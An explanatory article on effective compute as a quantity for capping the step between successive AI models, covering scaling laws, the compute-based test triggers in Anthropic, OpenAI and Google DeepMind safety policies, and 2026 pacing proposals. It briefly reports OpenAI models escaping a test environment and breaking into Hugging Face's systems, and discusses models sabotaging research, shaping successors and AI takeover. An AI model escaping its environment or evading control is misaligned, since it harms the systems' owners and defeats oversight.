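# Effective compute as the measured quantity for capping the step between AI models

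## What effective compute is and why a cap on it is proposed

Effective compute measures how much training has gone into an AI model, counting better methods as well as extra computation. It equals the computation spent on training multiplied by a factor for how much better the model's algorithms and data are than those of a fixed reference method. Researchers have mostly used it to forecast how fast AI will improve. Since 2023, some authors have also proposed using it, or something close to it, to limit how far a developer could go beyond the last model before having to meet some safety condition.

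### FLOP, loss and scaling laws

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it does well at some task, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for decimals. Raw training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, regardless of how efficient the training is.

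The counts are so large that people in the field use orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 proposal to slow the growth of training runs, estimates 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 10²⁴ for a large run the year before. The ratio is about 28, or a little under 1.5 OOM. Smaller increases are fractions of an OOM, so 0.2 OOM is growth of 58% and 0.5 OOM is roughly a tripling.

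A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses a similar definition from the British government, which covers models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A generation is a developer's next frontier model, as GPT-4 was after GPT-3.5. People can disagree about where one generation ends, because a developer can keep training an existing model and release the result under a new name.

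Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Researchers compute it on held-out text, which the model never saw in training. A model that typically gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39; at one in three, the loss falls to about 1.10. Perplexity, a term that has recently entered the policy debate, is the exponential of the loss, so those two models have perplexities of 4 and 3.

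A scaling law describes how loss falls along a smooth curve as a developer keeps its method fixed and uses more FLOP to train larger models on more data. In the usual form of the law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss above a floor that no amount of training can get below. If that fraction is one fifth, a loss 1.00 above the floor drops to 0.80 above it after the first tenfold increase, 0.64 after the second and 0.51 after the third. Each improvement is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies the same pattern to ability in general, with each step up taking multiplicatively more compute. The useful comparison between two models is therefore the ratio of their compute rather than the difference in FLOP.

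### Effective compute and the step

A scaling curve describes a particular method, and methods change. The field moved from LSTMs, an older neural network design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and developers learned to filter poor text out of their training data. Each change reduced the FLOP needed to reach the same performance. A graph in a newsletter post published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, plots capability against training compute and shows such a change as a shift of the whole curve to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more FLOP the old method would need to reach the same result. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency multiplier.

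effective compute = raw training compute × efficiency multiplier

Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on how quickly AI might automate most cognitive work, also defines effective compute as software times physical compute. In his example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses "effective FLOP" to mean physical FLOP adjusted for algorithmic progress. These definitions are precise enough for forecasting, but a rule would need a more precise one, such as a loss curve for one frozen reference method on which an auditor could place every later model.

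The step is the ratio of a model's effective compute to that of the model it follows. Take a developer whose new model uses 5 times the FLOP of its last one, with algorithms 3 times as efficient. The step is 5 × 3 = 15. With invented absolute figures it looks like this:

| | Last model | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute (FLOP) | 1 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 |
| Efficiency multiplier | 4 | 12 | 3 |
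| Effective compute | 4 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 15 |

The choice of reference method does not affect the ratio. If the reference method were twice as good, the two multipliers would be 2 and 6, and the step would still be 15. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the step is 1.18, the sum of 0.70 from FLOP and 0.48 from algorithms.

A cap is the largest step, or the largest growth per year, that a rule allows. Under a cap of 10, this developer could keep its better algorithms and use only 3.3 times the FLOP, or keep the fivefold increase in FLOP and only double its efficiency. This assumes that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. According to the Epoch AI post, that assumption is a simplification, because some methods gain more as the developer uses more compute, and their multiplier then has no single value.

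A simpler rule would cap raw FLOP, which a developer can count without any reference method. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for raw compute as a regulatory measure because it is easy to calculate, even before deployment, and because a developer that avoids the threshold by training with less compute will generally end up with a weaker model. They grant that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given performance, but they class this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. That is reasonable for a threshold that only has to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, but ordinary progress is a large part of what a cap on the step between models has to limit.

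The gains can be large. The Epoch AI author notes that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice exam after the same amount of training compute, and that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note on company safety policies, describes a more extreme case, in which a lab halves its compute requirement every year until its own AI systems triple the pace of that progress. The requirement then halves three times in twelve months, so effective compute grows 8 times with no change in FLOP. The note estimates that this is about the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

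A FLOP cap would still slow some of this. The Epoch AI author suspects that much of the measured gain comes from a handful of methods whose advantage grows with scale, and a developer that cannot scale up would miss that part of the gain. The evidence comes largely from experiments far smaller than a frontier training run, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the gain a cap on FLOP alone would prevent.

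### The case for a cap and the case against

Interest in such limits grew quickly in the second half of 2026. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026: *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. They worry that AI systems may soon do much of the work of designing their successors, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, since competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that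 two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints the full text and praises the signers for separating preparation from a call to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, thinks they understate the danger.

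The signers name no quantity that a pacing rule should limit. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to put it into operation. Candidates have begun to appear. Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" but did not say where the first limit should be set, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities research. A third kind of rule would cap the step in effective compute between a model and its predecessor.

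The argument for a cap is that people learn what is wrong with a model mostly by testing and using it, and that they should learn it before the developer builds the next one. After a small step, the tests and safeguards designed for the old model probably still fit the new one. After a large step they may not, and the developer finds this out only once the model exists. Forethought's note gives other reasons for "speed limits" on development. When progress is faster, a lab has to re-run its safety tests more often and get outside approval more quickly. It has less time to discover dangers that its tests don't cover, and whistleblowers have less time to speak up. A clear limit also reassures rival labs, which might otherwise feel they must rush to keep up. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring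 well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Davidson's best guess in his report is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, though he allows anything from 10 times to 100 million. On that best guess, a cap of 10 per generation means at least four generations and a cap of 100 means at least two, and each gives people a chance to stop and check the model if enough time passes before the next.

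A cap also delays useful systems along with dangerous ones, and it puts whoever obeys it at a disadvantage. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. The same worry applies between countries, though it may be smaller than many assume. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs trail American ones by six to seven months, would trail by 13 to 14 without the advantage of following closely behind, and would probably not take the lead if the US slowed down. A more basic objection is that effective compute may be the wrong thing to limit. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that nearly every major AI regulation relies on the belief that progress comes mainly from scaling up pretraining, the initial text-prediction phase, and that recent events have undermined this belief. A cap on the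 step has the same weakness if its multiplier comes from pretraining loss alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats the pace of progress as an imperfect proxy for risk, and two models with equal effective compute can differ greatly in how well their developers watch and control them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* puts the main limit on the compute companies use for research, which produces better algorithms, and keeps a cap on single training runs only as a backstop.

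While a cap keeps training runs small, factories go on making chips, and developers end up with far more computing power than they may use in one run. This compute overhang could let them scale up quickly if the cap lapses. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* warned in 2023 that, with a constant overhang, someone somewhere could fairly easily rush ahead. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines Plan A, a 2026 scenario in which a treaty slows AI progress while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. It estimates that a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI would go 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. One reply disputes this, arguing that compute is not the only input and that some experiments need weeks to give a result. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the same scenario, finds it unclear whether speed is a major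 cause of risk. The reviewer expects knowledge of alignment to grow gradually in the meantime, which would work against the added danger of a faster acceleration, but remains uncertain how risky it is to let the stock of chips grow. If speed matters little, the overhang is less of a worry, but the case for small steps is also weaker, because it rests largely on speed being dangerous.

Both sides assume that someone can measure how large a step is. FLOP is the easier part to measure. Forethought notes that one lab can roughly observe how much computing hardware another has, whereas advances in algorithms and data are hard to measure. The Epoch AI author collected published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in pretraining, and their error bars range from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year. For all training, the author's best guess is around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from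 2 to 50. If a model comes a year after its predecessor and uses 5 times the FLOP, that interval puts the step between 10 and 250 times. A cap of 30 would allow the model at the low end of the range and forbid it at the high end. These are outside estimates for the whole field, and a developer with records of its own experiments may know its efficiency multiplier much better. It is still an open question whether anyone knows the multiplier, or could learn it, precisely enough to base a rule on it.

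## Where policies and proposals have used effective compute

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promised in its safety policy to test for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown by a certain factor. None of them promised to keep the step between models below that factor, and all three have since removed it from their policies.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

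Anthropic adopted its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities get a higher AI Safety Level (ASL) and stricter precautions. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet reliable enough to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security measures in place.

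The promise depends on Anthropic noticing the danger in time. Anthropic (2023) explained that a developer trains models in discrete sizes, has trouble testing them partway through training, and needs a lot of time for serious tests, so it could train a model well past the danger threshold before anyone found out. To limit the overshoot, Anthropic committed to test its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to test every three months, because better fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and better tools can improve a model without any scaling up.

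Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. In practice, Anthropic meant to track how a model's abilities scale, for instance by its loss on a test set. It did not specify a baseline method or date from which to count improvements, so an outsider could not have repeated the calculation from the policy alone.

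Anthropic combined its testing interval of 4x with a safety buffer of 6x. It aimed to make its tests sensitive enough to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the tests give a warning at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 0.99 and gets no warning. The next test, at 3.96, gives a warning while the model is still a factor of 1.5 short of the danger, so Anthropic could keep training while it finished the tests. But if the company underestimated its algorithmic gains and a measured 4x was really 6x, that margin would be gone.

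This explains why the interval has to be smaller than the buffer, but not why it is 4x. An interval of 3x or 5x would also fit inside a 6x buffer, and the testing protocol does not derive the 4x or the 6x figure. Anthropic expected to tighten the interval for more dangerous models, perhaps to 2x.

A fourfold rise in effective compute only required Anthropic to run the tests. If the model passed, training continued, and the policy allowed the next model to use 10 or 100 times as much effective compute, as long as Anthropic paused to test along the way. If the model failed, Anthropic could continue once it had the next level's security measures in place, and otherwise had to stop and investigate. It could also decide that the tests had been too cautious, with a buffer larger than 6x, and write new ones. To do that, Anthropic had to estimate how much more effective compute would make a model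 dangerous, and a year later the company conceded that it could not do so with confidence.

### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet case

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, was an awkward case. In an internal test of fixing bugs or adding features to existing software from a plain-English description, it solved 64% of the problems. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model until then, had solved 38%. Yet Anthropic judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the fourfold trigger for effective compute. It tested the model for dangerous abilities anyway and kept it at ASL-2.

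The obvious criticism is that a trigger for testing significantly better models should fire when a model goes from solving little more than a third of the problems to solving nearly two thirds. A defender of the judgement can reply that a pass rate is not a ratio of compute. Comparing the two requires a curve showing how the pass rate rises as the developer adds compute to a fixed method.

A toy calculation shows how much the estimated step depends on the curve relating scores to effective compute. The odds of solving a problem rose from 0.61 (38 to 62) to 1.78 (64 to 36), a factor of 2.9. If the odds grow in proportion to effective compute, the step was 2.9x and the trigger was correctly not met. If they grow with its square root, the step was 8.4x and Anthropic should have run the full protocol. Anthropic is not known to have published its curve or its estimate of the step, so outsiders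 can't tell which figure is more accurate.

Another, less technical defence is that much of the improvement may have come from training after the text-prediction phase, which a measure based on loss mostly misses. The policy covered such gains with the three-month clock. On this view, the trigger worked as designed, and effective compute was never meant to capture everything that makes a model better at writing software. The same defence would not work for a cap on the step, because a developer could put its effort into whatever the measure left out.

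### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic changed the definition in Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October 2024 and split the testing into two stages. A quick preliminary check now decided whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if it had improved by 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

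The most exact definition in any version of Anthropic's policy is in a footnote. A K-fold increase in effective compute is an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on the relevant tasks equal to what Anthropic would get by training the baseline model with K times the compute.

In 2023, Anthropic had suggested measuring loss on a test set. It now planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, in areas such as coding and science, chosen for their relevance to dangerous abilities. A large jump in coding would therefore count for more than before. The definition also now covered only pretrained models. Anthropic used elapsed time to account for improvements made after pretraining, because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. It called the whole method an open research question and reserved the right to replace effective compute with a similar measure.

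Anthropic lengthened the time limit from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. In a review of the policy's first year, posted on its page of updates (Anthropic 2026), the company admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days past the limit and had run some of them without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. More seriously, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the 6x buffer. Its techniques could not predict with confidence how far a model was from danger, so it had used rough predictions instead. It thought the risk small as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic dropped the buffer in its 2024 policy.

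That failure is separate from the difficulty of measuring effective compute. A company could know that its new model has exactly 4 times the effective compute of the last one and still not know whether dangerous abilities appear at 5 times or at 50. This uncertainty also matters for a cap, because a cap of any size depends on a guess about how much can go wrong within one step.

In the 2024 policy, Anthropic also estimated that the effective compute of the world's leading models had grown about 35x a year between 2018 and early 2024, which suggests how often a fourfold trigger might go off. It multiplied three annual growth rates: 4.2x for compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training improvements. The first two come from published estimates by Epoch AI, and Anthropic marked the third as informal. At 35x a year, effective compute quadruples in a little under five months. But the fourfold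 trigger counted only pretrained models, so the post-training rate drops out, leaving growth of about 12x a year, or a quadrupling in nearly seven months. At the industry's average pace, the compute trigger and the six-month limit would therefore have gone off at about the same time, and a developer with no usable measure of effective compute could have relied on the six-month limit with little loss. The compute trigger would have made a difference when progress sped up, because it would have gone off before the six-month limit.

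Anthropic used the same figure to define a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research as two average years of growth in effective compute within one year. That is 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x. At that rate, effective compute would quadruple roughly every ten weeks. Reaching the threshold would have required much stronger security against theft and an argument that the models were not pursuing harmful goals of their own, but it would not have required Anthropic to slow growth back below the threshold.

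Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* twice in 2025 and kept the fourfold trigger both times. Version 2.2 (2025) repeats the footnote word for word, including the warning that the company might replace the concept of effective compute.

### The limits inside the trigger policies

Two footnotes in Anthropic's 2024 policy, both kept in 2025, come closer to a cap. If a model was found to be just below a dangerous threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger protections were ready. This would have capped the step case by case, at the company's discretion.

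The other footnote is stricter. Once a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not yet provide it, the company would not train any model with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more of the first model's effective compute. Anthropic planned to check this during pretraining and to pause if the new model reached that level.

Both limits applied only after tests had found something dangerous, or nearly so, and ended once Anthropic had put the protections in place. Neither covered an ordinary step from one safe model to the next. They show that a developer was once willing to stop a training run based on its own estimate of effective compute. A 1x limit requires an estimate good enough to tell whether a partly trained model has caught up with an existing one. This is easier than telling a ninefold step from an elevenfold one, because the developer can run the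 same tests on both models.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic removed the 4x trigger when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the figure appears only in the changelog entry for October 2024. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it analyses any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but it no longer defines "significantly" with a number.

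Anthropic's general reason for the rewrite was that a single company cannot make the world safe by holding itself back while others carry on. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also now prefers arguments for safety to fixed lists of requirements, which it found too rigid. Anthropic gives no specific reason in the changelog for dropping the fourfold trigger.

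Anthropic's threshold now measures progress in a company's overall abilities, though effective compute still appears in an example. The threshold is whether AI has doubled the rate of that progress, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. A footnote explains doubling with illustrative numbers. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9x, and a year at double the rate would bring something like 81x. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

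### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set the tightest interval. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it promised to run its risk tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Like Anthropic, it said the tests should leave a safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both dropped these figures when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

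| Policy | Rise in effective compute that led to tests | Other reasons to test or report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | every 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of better fine-tuning and similar methods |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | none | report every 3 to 6 months; a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
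| OpenAI, April 2025 | none | release of a new frontier model, among others |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | none | regular tests without a fixed interval |

If all three companies meant the same thing by effective compute, their factors of 2, 4 and 6 correspond to quite different lengths of time. Anthropic's estimate of growth in effective compute is 12x a year once post-training is excluded. At that rate, a doubling takes a little over three months, a quadrupling almost seven and a sixfold increase almost nine. It is unclear whether the companies did mean the same thing by the term. No developer is known to have published a calculation of effective compute for one of its own models, or a derivation of its factor. The factors look like three separate judgements about how often testing was practical.

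Three companies thought effective compute sensible enough to organise their testing around, and one of them even tied a pause to it. This gives limited support for using it to cap the step between models. A rough estimate is good enough when an error only means running tests a little early or late. Under a cap, an error of the same size could determine whether a training run is legal, and the company would have a strong reason to prefer the lower estimate.

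### The AI Futures Project proposals

The newest proposals for slowing AI development do not use effective compute. In August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, published four options for American regulation. It calls them tentative and would start with the simplest before moving to more complex ones.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers (inference), not to train new ones. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data during the pause, and their staff could keep making the models cheaper to run.

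The next rule would require a company to spend at least, say, 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The customer share lets companies keep earning money. Because a regulator would find it very hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more powerful, the company would have to publish the results of its safety research and, with some exceptions, the code. If it used this compute to improve its models, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would benefit too. The group would begin with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that misusing all of it would do little harm, and raise it once the rules work.

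A company could evade the customers' share by having an outside firm use its models to produce training data and send the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do with their models. Regulators would also measure the models' abilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

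A rule of this kind slows growth in both factors of effective compute, since a company limited to 5% of its chips can neither train as large a model nor run as many experiments to improve its algorithms. The rule does not require anyone to measure the efficiency multiplier, but it also does not limit the size of a step. A company could save its 5% for one very large run, and the jump would appear in the measured abilities only after the model existed.

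The group's alternative to shares of compute is an age limit on the models that help with AI research. Companies could use a model for that work only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group likes this partly because it delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself, and partly because the public would get to use each model before the company used it to develop the next one. The rule also restricts companies most when progress is fast. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research should find it easy to accept, since they would expect it to slow companies down very little. At the 35x a year that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, nine months amounts to about a 14-fold step in effective compute. An inspector would need only the date training ended and some way to tell whether a given use of a model counts as AI research.

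In principle, the group prefers a limit on risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's probability of causing a catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. The group arrives at this from an example with three companies, in which a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and good regulation could reduce that to about 40% without losing the lead over China. It admits that 1% a month is enormously high by aviation standards.

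The group prefers this to compute shares partly because a fixed share for research adds most of its extra time early on, while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather have the time later. Also, if a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals to the next one, it should take the model out of use, but a limit on compute gives it no incentive to do so. Risk estimates, however, are matters of judgement. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply to everyone alike, and cheating on them is easier to prove.

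The group never mentions effective compute. Its longer list of things a government might regulate includes the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and public releases of models, but not the size of the step between two models. Its arguments suggest why a cap on that step might not appeal to it. The group values compute shares because anyone with the records can check them, and risk limits because they directly target what it thinks matters. A cap on effective compute is harder to check than compute shares, because an auditor would have to work out the efficiency multiplier, and it targets risk less directly than a risk limit does.

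### Laws and agreements

As of October 2026, no law, bill or international agreement is known to cap effective compute. The 2023 proposal to limit its growth to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year has not been adopted. Laws that refer to training compute count raw FLOP, and they use the count to identify models that deserve more attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A commentary from the AI policy research institute GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. Lawmakers adopted the idea that developers should write down how they manage catastrophic risk, but none of the three laws limits the step from one model to the next.

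## Defining effective compute by matching loss on a reference curve

Anthropic's 2024 definition was based on comparing a new model with a baseline model trained with more compute. Turning such a comparison into a number requires a reference curve, which plots loss against training FLOP for one fixed training method. A later model's effective compute is the number of FLOP at which the curve reaches that model's loss.

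### Building and reading the curve

The procedure goes like this:

1. Fix the reference method. This means choosing the network design, the training data, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens, the pieces a model predicts one at a time) and the rules for adjusting settings as models get larger.
2. Train the method at several sizes. For each FLOP budget, train a few models that split the budget differently between model size and amount of text, and keep the lowest loss.
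3. Fit a curve through those losses. The usual form is loss = E + a × C^(−α), where C is the training FLOP.
4. Measure the new model's loss on the same held-out text and find the point on the curve with that loss.
5. Read off the FLOP at that point, which is (a / (loss − E))^(1/α). Dividing it by the FLOP the developer actually used gives the efficiency multiplier.

E is the irreducible loss, which reflects how unpredictable the text itself is. The rest of a model's loss is its reducible loss, and α sets how fast it falls with compute. At α = 0.093, each tenfold increase in FLOP removes about 19% of the reducible loss.

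The split matters because the same compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The FLOP count is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens. If the reference splits its budget badly, its loss is higher than it should be, and every later model looks more advanced than it is. According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), small mistakes in the split barely hurt performance, but a developer who keeps scaling up with the wrong split wastes a significant part of its compute. Poor tuning has a similar effect. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that, at small budgets, two adjustments to the training settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 per token.

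Researchers already use reference curves this way. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes ordinary models, which predict one token at a time, as the reference for diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds. It compares how steeply each kind's loss falls and how far apart the curves are.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one as a function f(C) such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C FLOP. If f(10²⁴) is 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to match the old method with 10²⁴, so a model trained that way has an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP on the old method's curve. The efficiency multiplier is the value of f at a single C, which is 4 in this example.

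### The step formula

Suppose a developer's last model has loss L1 and its new model has loss L2. Each has an effective compute of (a / (loss − E))^(1/α). Dividing the second by the first cancels a, which leaves

step = ((L1 − E) / (L2 − E))^(1/α)

The height of the curve cancels out, so an auditor needs only the two losses, the floor E and the exponent α. But the power 1/α is large, almost 11 at α = 0.093, so a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute.

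The table gives the step between two illustrative models, with reducible losses of 0.50 and 0.43, under different assumptions about the reference curve.

| Exponent α | Floor E | Reducible losses | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | as assumed | 0.50 and 0.43 | 5.1 |
| 0.154 | as assumed | 0.50 and 0.43 | 2.7 |
| 0.093 | 0.05 higher | 0.45 and 0.38 | 6.2 |
| 0.093 | 0.05 lower | 0.55 and 0.48 | 4.3 |

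The exponent of 0.093 comes from Gundlach and colleagues, and 0.154 from the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling work by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. The two teams used different training data and tokenizers, so their losses are not on the same scale, and the gap between 5.1 and 2.7 can't be attributed to measurement error alone. Another team, using the same tokenizer as Gundlach and colleagues on slightly different data, found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, which give steps between 4.1 and 5.2, in much closer agreement with 5.1. Even so, a regulator choosing between the two published curves would be choosing between a step of about 3 and one of about 5.

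The older curve in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) would give an even smaller ratio. It has an exponent of about 0.052 and no floor. If E is 1.9, the two models have total losses of 2.40 and 2.33, and on that curve their effective compute differs by a factor of only 1.8.

An error of 0.05 in the floor, E, is small compared with the differences between published estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, and a later reanalysis of the same data put it at 1.8. Gundlach and colleagues, who list these values, use 1.9 for their own data, and other fits range from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of this variation is real, since E depends on the text, but that can't explain the gap between 1.69 and 1.8, because both estimates come from the same data.

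The effect of a wrong floor depends on which losses the reference runs reach. If they reach the losses of the two models, the fitted curve has to pass through those points, so a floor that is too high comes with an exponent that is too high, and the two errors nearly cancel. If all the reference runs are small, the error doesn't show up in the data. At a reducible loss of 3, shifting E by 0.05 barely changes the fit, but 0.05 is more than a tenth of the strong model's reducible loss. The table's 4.3 and 6.2 were calculated with α fixed, so they apply to this second case.

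The new model's loss also has to be measured accurately. If the true loss is 0.01 higher than the measured one, the step is 4.0 instead of 5.1, and if it is 0.01 lower, the step is 6.5.

### When the curves are not parallel

If a better method helps by the same factor at every scale, the reducible losses of the two methods form parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and f(C) is constant. If the slopes differ, f(C) changes with C.

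Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference when they trained LSTMs and modern Transformers of many sizes on the same text. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many FLOP as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as many to reach 2.5. Any figure for the Transformer's advantage therefore has to come with the scale at which it was measured.

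The choice of reference curve also changes the step. The two models in the example are 9.5 times apart on the LSTM curve and 5.1 times apart on the Transformer curve. Both curves use the same data, tokenizer and floor, so they would disagree even if every measurement were perfect. In general, a step on the LSTM curve equals the step on the Transformer curve raised to the power 1.39. If a developer trains the same Transformer again with ten times the FLOP and improves nothing else, its step is 10 on the Transformer curve and 24 on the LSTM curve. A cap of 15 would therefore allow the model if the rule used the Transformer curve but forbid it if the rule used the LSTM curve.

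Gundlach and colleagues show the same thing over a series of years. They consider a sequence of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, with training compute growing exponentially as it has historically. Measured against LSTMs, the models' efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers, which use the whole network for each token, it stays at about 2. The models and their FLOP are identical in both comparisons. The 63% is uncertain because it comes from extending fitted curves and nobody trained the whole sequence, but the argument depends only on the two growth rates being different. If a developer's FLOP grew fourfold each year, its yearly step in effective compute would be 4 measured against dense Transformers and about 6.5 measured against LSTMs.

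The compute-equivalent gain can change with scale even when the network architecture stays the same. Before 2022, the usual advice for dividing training compute between model size and text came from the 2020 scaling laws, which led to larger models and less text than the Chinchilla law does. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that switching to the Chinchilla law gives a gain of 1.75 for models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of Google's much larger PaLM.

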